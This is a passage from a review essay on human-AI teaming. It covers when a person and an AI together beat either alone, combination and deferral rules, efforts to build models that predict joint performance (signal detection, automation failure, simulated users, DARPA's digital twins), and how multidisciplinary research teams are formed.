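Two members of strength 1 make a pair of strength 1.20 if their correlation is 0.4, but only 1.08 if it is 0.7. So if a person has a correlation of 0.4 with a machine and 0.7 with another person, they gain more from the machine than from an equally good person. The machine remains the better partner until its strength drops below about 0.79. If two machines also have a correlation of 0.7, a machine more than about 1.27 times as strong as the person would do better with another machine like itself.

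Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. They found it only when the person and the machine had fairly similar accuracy. Complementarity differs from synergy because a mixed pair can beat its better member and still lose to two machines. It is the relevant test for an organisation that can have either a person or a second AI check an AI's work.

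A person who is less accurate than the models can still improve a team. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues gave neuroscience experts and three language models two versions of a research summary, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models did slightly better than the experts. The researchers then multiplied each member's vote by its confidence and by a weight learned from other cases, and added the results. Adding a human improved every team of models. When they removed the confidence scores, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams without one.

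Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than the experts because they expected that people would have nothing to add to a far better model. The models were versions of Llama 2, and today's leading models are far stronger. The result shows that a weaker member can help, but it gives little reason to expect that people would still help today's models on this task.

### Why confidence gives no guarantee

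These two studies fitted their combination rules to cases with known answers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines what a team can guarantee without such data. In its setting, two or more members face a yes-or-no question, and each gives a calibrated probability of "yes". A fixed rule turns these probabilities alone into an answer. The score is the share of right answers, and the rule must work for every possible set of cases.

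They then require only that the rule never do worse than the *least* accurate member. They prove that any rule meeting this requirement must always follow the same member, except when that member is at exactly 50% or some member is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and trusting whoever is more confident both fail the requirement.

An example built in the same way as their proof shows how this can happen. Here are 18 cases, with each member's probability of "yes":

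| Cases | Right answer | Human | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.54 |
| 1 | yes | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | yes | 1 | 3/4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | no | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | yes | 3/4 | 1 | 0.88 |

Both members are calibrated. For instance, the human gives a probability of 3/4 in eight cases, and the answer is "yes" in six of them. Each member alone gets 15 of the 18 right. The average of their probabilities is above one half in all 18 cases, so a team that averages always answers "yes" and gets only 14 right. A team that follows its more confident member gets the same 14 right.

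A probability of 3/4 is accurate over all eight cases but badly wrong in the two where the other member gives 1/3. Neither member can know this from their own record. Someone with a record of both members' answers and the outcomes would see that the correct answer is always "no" when one member gives 1/3 and the other gives 3/4, and could get all 18 cases right.

Peng and colleagues' theorem covers rules that use a separate probability for each case. It rules out a guarantee, but not synergy itself, so averaging may well work on a particular task. Campagner and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules that depend only on the members' accuracies. The theorem also applies only when the score counts right answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging never does worse than the worst member.

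The exception for certainty suggests a cautious approach in which one member makes every decision unless the other is completely certain. For any bolder arrangement, the team needs either to know that its members' errors are independent or to have data on how they perform together. It can't assume that a person and an AI err independently, so in practice it needs to collect the data. A doctor who sees an AI's percentage but never learns how their disagreements turned out lacks that data and doesn't know whether their errors are independent.

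### AI systems that defer to a person

One way to use such data is to train an AI to hand over the cases that a person would handle better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions, a classifier that answers and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The ideal rejector passes on a case when

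Pr(expert is right on this case) ≥ Pr(AI is right on this case).

Either the AI or the expert answers each case, so the expert has no AI answer to over-rely on and has less to do. If the AI in the earlier example kept its 60 high-confidence cases and passed the other 40 to the expert, the pair would again score 85.

That sum assumes that the person finds the 40 cases no harder than the rest. If those cases are blurred scans that people also misread, and the person gets only 55% right, the pair scores 57 + 22, or 79, which is worse than the AI alone. The rejector therefore has to learn how accurate the expert is on different kinds of cases, as well as how accurate the AI is. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists the requirements for this as recorded expert answers on cases with known outcomes and experts who remain available once the system is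 in use.

Most such systems also assume that the expert's reliability never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A rejector trained on their average reliability would send them too many cases when they are tired and too few when they are fresh.

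Mou and colleagues built a rejector that takes account of time and of the expert's recent record. In tests on photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators, it improved the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over ordinary deferral. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody has yet tried the system with working clinicians. The rejector tracks the expert's performance only through the cases it passes on, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may not detect when the expert has recovered.

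### Answers that neither member had

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a more basic limit of deferral with a task that has four possible answers. Put in medical terms, suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases. The AI sees the vital signs, which narrow the choice to two diseases. The doctor hears the patient's history, which also narrows it to two, but only the true disease is in both pairs. Each has to guess between two diseases and is right half the time.

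Deferring to the doctor or to the AI gives 50% accuracy, whatever the rule for choosing between them. Even someone who could always tell which one had guessed right would reach only 75%, because both guesses are wrong in a quarter of cases. But if the doctor tells the AI the relevant part of the history, the pair can identify the disease every time. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train systems to ask the expert for information instead of a verdict. Because experts' time is limited, the systems are trained to ask only where the information should help most.

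The condition on disagreements does not cover this kind of gain, because it assumes that the team only chooses between two fixed answers. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish such choosing from an exchange in which both sides update their views and may reach an answer that neither proposed, as when a doctor questions a language model about a diagnosis. The starting answers then predict the result less well. In the running example, the ceiling of 94 no longer applies, because discussion might solve some of the six cases that both members got wrong.

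It might also lead them to abandon some of the 56 that both got right, and there are many more of those to lose. The spinal X-ray study gives an idea of the risk, although it involved a second look at the case and no conversation. When the clinician and the AI had both been wrong, the final answer was right in 10 of 14 cases. When both had been right, it was wrong in 16 of 177. Changing agreed answers therefore introduced six more errors than it corrected, even though the teams abandoned right answers at a far lower rate than wrong ones.

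## What would a model that predicts joint performance need?

Whether a team beats its better member depends on how often it sides with whichever member is right, and researchers usually run a trial to measure this. A predictive model would estimate it beforehand and, given a person, an AI and a task, predict numerically how well they will do together. A hospital could then compare two ways of presenting an AI's advice before building either.

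The National Academies committee made such models one of its research objectives (2-4). It asked for numerical predictions of how operators perform in routine and failure conditions, across different team compositions, processes and designs. It also wanted the models to account for unexpected events, situation awareness, trust, and biases in the people and the AI. The committee judged that earlier work had described the relevant factors but had not produced computational models or measured how much each factor matters.

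That assessment slightly undervalues older research. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) had modelled one operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles in order to predict how changes in the team's composition or the system's design would affect performance. The committee did recommend building on existing approaches, several of which meet part of its objective.

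### Eight requirements

Some of these requirements come directly from the objective and others from the trials described so far.

- The errors of both partners, case by case, since their average scores don't reveal the error overlap.
- What the person sees. In the Ohio State experiment, a solid red bar drowned out the annotations beside it. A model that knows only the AI's accuracy would predict the same result for every display.
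- A rule for when the person follows the AI. We can work out the running example's score of 82 because we know how often the person accepted right and wrong advice. A predictive model has to derive those rates from something known in advance, such as each member's confidence.
- Workload and time. Someone who checks every answer at ten cases an hour may accept everything at sixty.
- Learning and changing trust. People may treat the hundredth piece of advice differently from the first, especially if they find out which answers were wrong.
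- Changes to the AI after release. The committee wanted research to follow performance across shifts, software updates and longer periods.
- Events outside the AI's training data, where its past accuracy is a poor guide.
- A test on new people, new tasks and new AI models. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any old data.

An update that improves the AI can make the team worse. Suppose a crew has 100 photographs to check, 20 taken at night and another 10 in fog. The old AI is wrong on all the night photographs and right on the other 80. The crew has learned to ignore it at night and gets 14 of those 20 right unaided, so the team scores 94. The new AI is right at night and wrong only in fog, so it scores 90 alone. If the crew still ignores the AI at night and trusts it otherwise, it gets the same 14 night photographs right but now accepts 10 wrong answers in fog, and the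 team scores 84. A model that predicted the team's score without accounting for the crew's habits would have predicted an improvement.

No existing model meets all eight requirements. The main families start from quite different information:

| Family | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Signal detection models | How well the person and the aid each tell signals from noise, and a way of combining their judgements | Accuracy of the aided person |
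| Models of automation failure | How much of the job the machine does, the layout of the displays, how often things change | Routine performance, and how well the person copes with a failure |
| Cognitive models of reliance | People's recorded choices with an AI | How likely a person is to follow the AI on a given case |
| Learned or simulated users | Recordings of people at work, or a language model with instructions | The person's next action or message |

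### A person aided by an alarm

Signal detection theory treats a yes-or-no judgement as a noisy measurement that someone compares with a threshold. A nurse who hears a faint irregular beat might call a doctor only if the evidence seems strong enough. A nurse with a lower threshold misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to control rooms and cockpits, where a person checks a process when an automatic alarm sounds. They modelled the alarm and the person as observers of partly correlated noisy channels, which allows for shared errors. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that large gains are possible if designers take the operator's workload into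 account.

An alarm that is better by itself can lead to worse joint performance, as an invented example shows. Among 1,000 readings there are 20 real faults. A sensitive alarm catches 18 of them and raises 40 false alarms, and a stricter one catches 15 and raises 10. If a missed fault is as bad as 20 false alarms, the sensitive alarm is better by itself, because its errors are equivalent to 80 false alarms and the stricter one's to 110. But suppose the operator has time to check only 29 alarms. The sensitive alarm goes off 58 times, so the operator checks half of those alarms and finds about 9 faults. The stricter one goes off 25 times, so the operator checks every alarm and finds 15.

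The model therefore covers error overlap and workload, and a designer can use it to choose which setting to try. Predicting a score, though, also requires specifying how the person combines the alarm with their own judgement. Many researchers assume that people lower their threshold after a "yes" from the aid and raise it after a "no", but by less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that this assumption is little help in forecasting because it doesn't specify how much less.

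They tested seven rules with no such adjustable part. Each takes only the accuracy of the person alone and of the aid alone. Accuracy here means sensitivity, written *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. Someone who detects 84% of signals and gives a false alarm on 16% of the other cases has a *d*′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. An aid with rates of 93% and 7% has a *d*′ of 3. If their errors are independent and the person weights the two sources of evidence ideally, the pair's *d*′ is

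√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6,

which is about 96% accuracy.

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in which a total of 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange. The majority colour had only a 52% share on average. Participants judged 100 images alone and another 100 with an aid, and learned after each image whether they had been right. They were told truthfully that the aid was right 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

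These are the rules' average errors, as predicted *d*′ minus actual *d*′:

| How the pair decides | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights both sources of evidence ideally | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Weights both sources equally | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Person shifts their threshold ideally after the aid's answer | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Answers "blue" only if both do | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
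| More accurate member decides everything | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Person follows the aid at random, 93% of the time | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Coin toss settles disagreements | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

People did far worse than the ideal. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they could have scored 93% by always copying the aid. Showing them a number for the strength of the evidence had no detectable benefit, though they had been told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right.

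The best forecast came from the rule in which people follow the aid at random, with a probability equal to its reliability. But participants leaned towards the aid's answer much less than the rule predicted, by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. Because the rule got the score roughly right but not the behaviour behind it, a designer could use it as a rough benchmark for a similar aid, but not to predict what happens if the display changes or explanations are added.

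*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found people closest to the least efficient rules, this time when they had to decide whether two faces belonged to the same person. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's reliability and found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Because the shortfall depends on both the aid and the task, a forecaster can't predict joint performance by subtracting a fixed amount from the ideal.

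This is good evidence of the kind described in the last requirement, because it comes from new people and new tasks. But in the dot experiments, a computer drew the aid's evidence from a bell curve without analysing the image, so an image that was unusually hard for the person was no harder for the aid. That made joint performance easier to predict than it is in practice, where the same blurred scan may be hard for both the person and the AI. The sessions also lasted about 45 minutes, with no competing tasks and no update to the aid.

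### When the automation fails

Human-factors researchers have concentrated on failure, the committee's other condition. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Height stands for the degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more of the work or moves from assessing a situation to deciding and acting. Wickens summarises a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, in which more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed.

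In one of Wickens's examples, people steered a simulated robot arm by hand, steered it with a guidance line on the screen, or watched an autopilot follow the line. After several hours' practice with perfect automation, they completed six more runs without a fault. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates and directed the arm into a table, and the collision warning failed too. The autopilot had given the best speed and accuracy in the routine runs, but its users handled the failure worst. The guidance line improved routine performance somewhat and did little to worsen how people handled the failure.

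For a designer, the choice depends on how common failures are. Suppose an autopilot scores 95 in routine cases and 20 in failures, while a guidance line scores 90 and 60. If a share *f* of the cases are failures, the autopilot has the higher average when

95(1 − *f*) + 20*f* > 90(1 − *f*) + 60*f*,

that is, when fewer than one case in nine is a failure. (The scores are invented, and if a failure can kill someone, its score should be much lower than 20.)

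The analogy predicts only the direction of an effect. To get numbers, Wickens and his colleagues model where the operator looks. The chance of looking at a display rises with how much it stands out, how often the operator expects something to happen there and how much that information matters. It falls with the effort of moving the eyes to it. An operator who expects nothing to go wrong will rarely look at a display in the corner, so the model can predict that they will be slow to notice a fault there. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) checked a model of visual attention against pooled data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected dangers.

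In *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human-Automation Interaction*, Sebok and Wickens describe three design tools they built on these ideas, for flight management, a robot arm and the control of an environmental process. The first tool ranked three flight management designs in the same order as experts did, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and experts' opinions are not a measure of operators' performance. The tests of the other two tools are closer to what the committee wanted. The second test compared predicted complacency with that of real operators, and the third compared predicted and actual times to find and repair faults under four kinds of automation. *MIDAS-FAST*, by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, describes the robot-arm tool, which NASA funded. *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator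 Responses*, by Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, covers the sudden jump in workload when automation fails, and acknowledges that many such tools are complex.

The degree of automation also leaves out a lot of what the person sees. Wickens describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended ways to avoid collisions. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights, and they coped much better with this first failure, although the aid did the same share of the work for both groups. The attention model can include a new display, but it has more trouble accounting for whether the person understands it.

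These models mostly treat a failure as an event that a watchful operator could see on an instrument. A language model's mistake may be a plausible sentence in the middle of a correct report, and a person can read it without noticing the error. For such mistakes, the models lack the first requirement, a record of which errors the AI makes and which of them this person can detect.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a model that predicts joint performance is practical. Replying to David Kaber, whose work the committee cites in objective 2-4, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so experimental data can't be used to deduce how people will perform in them. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their argument seems right for a whole power station during a serious incident. It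 is less convincing for narrower questions, such as how long an operator will take to notice a particular fault on a particular display, because a modeller can test an answer and correct it if it is wrong.

### Inferring what makes people follow the AI

Neither family explains very well why a person accepts one answer and rejects the next. One way to find out is to ask people for their own answer first, but that may change how they use the advice. In 2022 Heliodoro Tejeda, Mark Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem with a cognitive model that treats the person's own answer as hidden. The model uses what people do without help to estimate what they would probably have answered, then infers from their final choices when they followed the AI.

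They tested the method in two experiments, one that showed the AI's answer from the start and one that first asked for the person's own. The inferred strategies closely tracked the ones people used. The method supplies the rule for how people follow the AI, and it lets researchers study people in the arrangement a clinic would use. But it can infer a strategy only from choices people have already made with an AI. For a display or an AI that nobody has tried, researchers can only assume that people will behave as they did with the last one.

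A less theoretical approach is to use machine learning to train a program to imitate people from recordings. Micah Carroll and colleagues did this in 2019 with a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks have to prepare and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. They recorded people playing, trained a simple model to imitate them, and trained an AI partner to cooperate with that model. When paired with the model, this AI did significantly better than AIs that had trained with copies of themselves. It also tended to do better with real people, but by a smaller margin.

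The smaller advantage with real people is to be expected, because an AI trained with an imitation can learn to fit the imitation's peculiarities as well as the human habits it captures. Real people also adjust to their partner during a game, which a fixed imitation of past games does not do. Still, even a crude model of people helped build a better partner, though that is easier than forecasting the team's score.

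### Do simulated people give real results?

Since then, researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for people, which requires no recordings of the task. For example, a developer tells the model to play a customer who wants to change a flight, and it talks to the AI under test. Developers also train assistants on such conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), nobody had systematically studied how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with real people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also identifies a gap in research comparing simulated and real participants, and studies both.

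The most thorough comparison is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves an airline or shop customer, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer instead, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the simulators behaved. People often wrote very short messages (29% of their turns, against 1% for GPT-4o), left out details and complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give their order number and other details at once, so the agent seldom had to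 work out what the customer meant. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

They also calculated the gap between success with each simulator and success with people, averaged over five groups of tasks from hard to easy. For GPT-4o the gap was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. But on style of communication, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people scored 87.4 for resemblance to each other. Like the rule that followed the aid at random, GPT-4o predicted the score fairly well but modelled the behaviour poorly. Anyone who used it to choose between an agent that asks good questions and one that doesn't could easily be misled, because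 the simulated customer rarely leaves the agent anything to ask about.

Better language models did not reliably make better simulators. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a GPT-5-mini simulator how people differ from it, using 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the human ones, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

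Before a model can predict joint performance, its users have to decide whether it should predict the benchmark's score or people's own judgment of success, because the two often differ. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches the expected one. People thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and they judged 33% of the conversations it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of the people may have been too generous, and the benchmark has known faults.

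The people in this study were also acting, since they had no real flight to change. They all dealt with the same agent, so the study doesn't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly. A correct ranking would be enough for many developers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

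### DARPA's digital twins

DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (EMHAT) programme is more ambitious than studying a single conversation between a customer and an agent. DARPA wants to use generative AI to create "digital twins" of varied human teammates and have them work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military operations. Researchers would then measure how many tasks the teams complete compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to what the simulated people do. This is close to objective 2-4, but it uses simulation instead of equations.

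*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explored using digital twins to study how trust in an AI teammate develops. By January 2025 the programme's first phase had finished with about 700 simulations, each with two digital twins and one AI agent, according to FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025). With that many runs, if teams completed 70% of their tasks, the margin of error from chance would be about 3 points either way. But more runs would not correct for twins that are more cooperative than people, nor would they remove the 14-point difference on τ-bench between the most helpful simulators and people.

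*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) compared teams simulated in the project's system, VirT-Lab, with real teams. The real teams were groups of three people who searched a building in the game Minecraft for 35 victims, with help from AI advisers. One member moved victims, one treated them and one cleared obstacles. Almutairi and colleagues ran 20 simulations of the mission with language models in the three roles, and gave the simulated members a version of the questionnaire the people had answered.

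The simulated members rated their teamwork lower than the people did on all six scales, which included communication, coordination and trust. The gap was widest for coordination and leadership and narrowest for trust. Almutairi and colleagues take the small gap in trust as a sign that the simulation approximated how people saw their teammates. But they had set the level of trust themselves, high in ten runs and low in the other ten, and had based the members' traits on the real participants' averages, so some of the agreement resulted from the setup. The comparison also uses only questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether simulated teams rescue as many victims as real ones or fail in the same places.

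In another test, Almutairi and colleagues switched off parts of the system and ran each reduced version three times on the easiest map. When the team members could not talk to each other, they still rescued all 35 people, in an average of 718 steps compared with 731 for the full system. Without help with navigation, they rescued only 14. The researchers think communication was not critical to such an easy search, and they may be right. But a simulation in which communication makes no difference can't be used to predict how a team will be affected by an AI that communicates too little, as the synthetic drone pilot did.

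Simulated people can still be useful before a trial for finding instructions that confuse everyone or an agent that crashes halfway, and for suggesting which of fifty designs to try on real people. But there is not yet much reason to trust their predictions of joint performance, because the closest comparison with real outcomes showed errors in both directions.

### Would the model go out of date with the AI?

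It takes months to collect data on people working with an AI, fit a model and test it on new participants, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI. If researchers have to rebuild the whole model for each new version, it would be quicker to run a trial with that version instead.

One reply is that only part of the model has to change. If researchers describe the person and the AI separately, they could change only the AI's description and reuse the person's habits from the running example (how often the person keeps a right answer or adopts one from the AI), as in the move to another clinic. Suppose a new AI is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the person's. Out of 100 cases, only the person would be right on 7 and only the AI on 27. The team would get 87 right, fewer than the 90 the new AI would get by itself. Researchers could make this forecast without new participants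 by testing the new AI on cases that people have already answered.

Such a model does need people's habits to last. *Leaving money on the table* gives some evidence that they do, because its participants did not increase their reliance enough when the aid was better. This underuse hurts the team but makes its performance easier to predict. The same kind of underuse appeared in studies with dots in 2017 and faces in 2024. However, different participants had the better and worse aids, and nobody followed the same people through months of updates. The nurses in Ohio, by contrast, relied too much on predictions that were badly wrong. So whatever stays constant in people must be more general than a fixed rate of acceptance, perhaps how they weigh confidence or how quickly they learn from feedback.

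The description of the AI might also last longer if it covered broad abilities, such as reasoning or communication, instead of scores on particular tasks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They cite an analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks in which three underlying abilities explained most of the differences. They expect such abilities to predict performance on tasks nobody has tested, even for a general medical assistant. That is optimistic, because the eye-screening system in Thailand had the ability it needed and still ran into trouble from poor light and slow connections. Their proposal also concerns AI alone, and two AIs with equal reasoning ability may make quite different mistakes for a person to catch.

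A short trial after each update could check whether people's habits have changed, but as the AI improves, it gets harder to check whether people catch its mistakes. Estimating a rate to within about 10 percentage points takes 70 to 95 relevant cases. With the new AI, researchers would need about 270 ordinary cases to find enough in which only the AI is right. They would need more than 1,300 to find enough in which only the person is right, which are the cases that test whether people catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can save time by picking cases the AI is known to get wrong, but people who meet many errors in one session may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

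## How can multidisciplinary teams be formed and made to work?

A model that predicts joint performance needs a record of the AI's errors, which computer scientists can supply, and an account of how people use advice, which usually has to come from another discipline. Several groups have therefore proposed combining the disciplines in one team. They have written more about who should be on the team than about how to get its members to work together, and there is little evidence on whether such teams build better AI systems.

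### Who belongs on the team?

The National Academies committee proposed four clusters of competence, in a mix that would depend on the research question: computer science, human factors engineering, sociotechnical science (how a technology and the organisation that uses it affect each other) and systems engineering. The committee put computer science at the core because the people who build an AI system will always be computer scientists or something close to it. Every team therefore needs computer scientists, but that doesn't necessarily mean they should lead it. In the Thai clinics, for example, the team eased the problem by changing a referral rule, without changing the model.

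This scheme has no separate cluster for cognitive science, whereas Xu and Gao list it alongside AI and computer science, human-computer interaction and human factors. The difference may be partly one of labels, since the committee discusses methods such as cognitive task analysis under human factors and systems engineering. But a predictive model needs an equation for how much weight a nurse gives to an AI's advice, and a team hired strictly from the four clusters could include someone who can observe nurses at work but nobody who can write that equation.

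The committee also wanted the disciplines to share testbeds, which are simulated or real settings where researchers can study people and AI doing a task. A testbed should suit both researchers who write code and those who study people, and should work remotely as well as in person. Ideally it would be modular, so that researchers could swap one dataset, algorithm or decision aid for another without rebuilding the rest.

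Suppose a computer scientist has three versions of a route planner and a human-factors researcher has four displays. In a modular testbed, they can try all 12 combinations on the same missions and see whether the same planner is best with every display. If they worked in separate laboratories, one would rank the planners and the other the displays, and neither would find out if the best planner did badly with the best display.

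The committee considered simulation suitable for basic research but warned that a testbed without real-world uncertainty would lack a critical element. It suggested disaster management as a possible stand-in for military operations.

### What gets in the way?

The disciplines have different standards of evidence. A computer scientist can run a model on thousands of stored cases overnight and counts a higher score as progress. A human-factors researcher may have 30 participants and wants a controlled comparison. Systems engineers traditionally check a system against a list of requirements. The committee pointed out that most guidance on writing requirements for military systems assumes that software performs the same way every time, but systems based on machine learning may not.

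In medicine, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should evaluate physicians working with AI, and notes that studies comparing AI against physicians are still common. But it proposes comparing physicians who have AI only to physicians who don't, which leaves out the baseline of AI working alone.

Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* that human-factors research is often criticized for having too many surveys of college students and too few studies of how experts behave. They think the criticism is fair, but defend student surveys as what researchers with little money and few contacts can manage early in their careers.

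Studies of people are also slow. The fieldwork in the Thai clinics took eight months, while many software teams work in "sprints" of a few weeks. If a developer updates a model every six weeks, five updates will come out during an eight-month study. The committee wanted user tests before every software update, especially one that changes what the system displays or how it behaves. Retraining a model can change its behaviour unintentionally, so developers could skip very few of these tests.

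The committee cites a review of rapid software development for safety-critical uses. The reviewers recommended a "sprint 0", in which the team studies the work and the users' needs and agrees on an overall design before the later sprints. Much of what the team learns in a sprint 0, such as the lighting in a clinic, will still apply after the model has been replaced several times.

Separate publication venues are probably an obstacle too, because a computer scientist whose career depends on papers at AI conferences gains less from publishing in a human-factors journal. But the evidence for this is weak, because the reviews that mapped the field did not count citations between the two kinds of venue.

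Few people can work in two of the fields. The committee blamed the gaps between fields partly on "silos" and partly on a lack of formal programmes that make people proficient in more than one, though it gave no figures. Xu, who has a doctorate in psychology with an emphasis on human factors and a master's degree in computer science, is one exception. Someone with that background is more likely to know whether a user's complaint calls for changing a threshold, which takes minutes, or training a new model.

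Finally, projects often bring in human-factors staff after the main decisions have been made. Maia Cook, a human-factors practitioner and one of Wong's co-authors, describes developers who build an AI and then give it to users to see what they do with it. By then the developers have decided which tasks the AI will do and who has the authority to overrule it, often unaware of the decades of research on such choices. Cook bases this account on professional experience and gives no count of projects.

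Wong and colleagues give an example of the harm a late start can do. Navy personnel who received a poorly tested AI prototype distrusted it immediately and made little use of it. Their use did not recover over two weeks, despite several software patches. Two weeks is a short time, but the case suggests that developers can't always repair the damage after giving users a poorly tested system.

Late changes are also expensive. Software engineers use "technical debt" for choices that save time now but make later changes costly or impossible. The committee cites a literature review in which the most common causes of such debt in architecture and design included poor understanding of the system's requirements and too little testing. Human-factors staff could help with both at the start.

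The committee wanted to keep rapid development, which lets developers respond as users' needs become clearer. It recommended adding human-factors work to the process and rating each system's readiness for human use on an existing scale from 1 to 9. A manager could then see when a model was technically ready to release but nobody had tried it with representative users.

### A Navy workshop

The US Navy found the committee's 57 research objectives too many to pursue at once. It held a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific with 23 human-factors and computer scientists from universities, industry and government. Three active-duty sailors also took part, though the abstract of Wong and colleagues' paper counts the sailors among the 23. The group settled on five priorities:

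| Time frame | Priority |
|---|---|
| Near term | Metrics for how effective a human-AI team is |
| Near term | Testbeds for human-AI teams |
| Medium term | How people and AI should share tasks |
| Long term | AI that is aware of its human teammates |
| Long term | Multidisciplinary teams to develop human-AI teams |

The last row is surprising because the other four priorities already seem to need multidisciplinary teams. The group put the two long-term priorities last because they are technically complex and raise organisational difficulties for the armed forces. Getting experts to work together for years in the organisations that employ them is evidently harder than getting them to agree on a list of priorities.

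The workshop produced a list of priorities, which the participants describe as still open to change, but no testable system. The participants also noted that researchers lacked easily reconfigurable open-source testbeds and a central collection of realistic tasks to run on them. *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025) concerns experiments with the Navy's own systems, such as a planning aid for unmanned vehicles that identifies constraints, offers alternative plans and explains them. Such experiments could supply some of the missing tasks.

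Wong and colleagues also describe a small study that shows what the disciplines can do together. Corey Fallon and a colleague showed people a selection of an image classifier's training pictures, some labelled correctly by the classifier and some wrongly. The participants learned which visual features confused the classifier and could then correctly predict how it would perform. The study required access to the classifier's training data and errors, and knowledge of how people learn from examples.

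### An institute and a framework

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a more permanent arrangement, the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making. Its director, Aarti Singh, is a professor of machine learning, and its research co-director, Cleotilde Gonzalez, studies how people make decisions. Both work at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026 they and six co-authors published a framework for human-AI teams. The co-authors' workplaces include a medical school, a business school, Microsoft Research and a department of industrial engineering. The NSF and the institute funded the research, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*.

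In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, plus processes that coordinate the three. For each, they describe what people and AI do well and badly and how to combine them. For memory, an AI can keep track of past decisions and of who knows what, while people check that its records are accurate and up to date.

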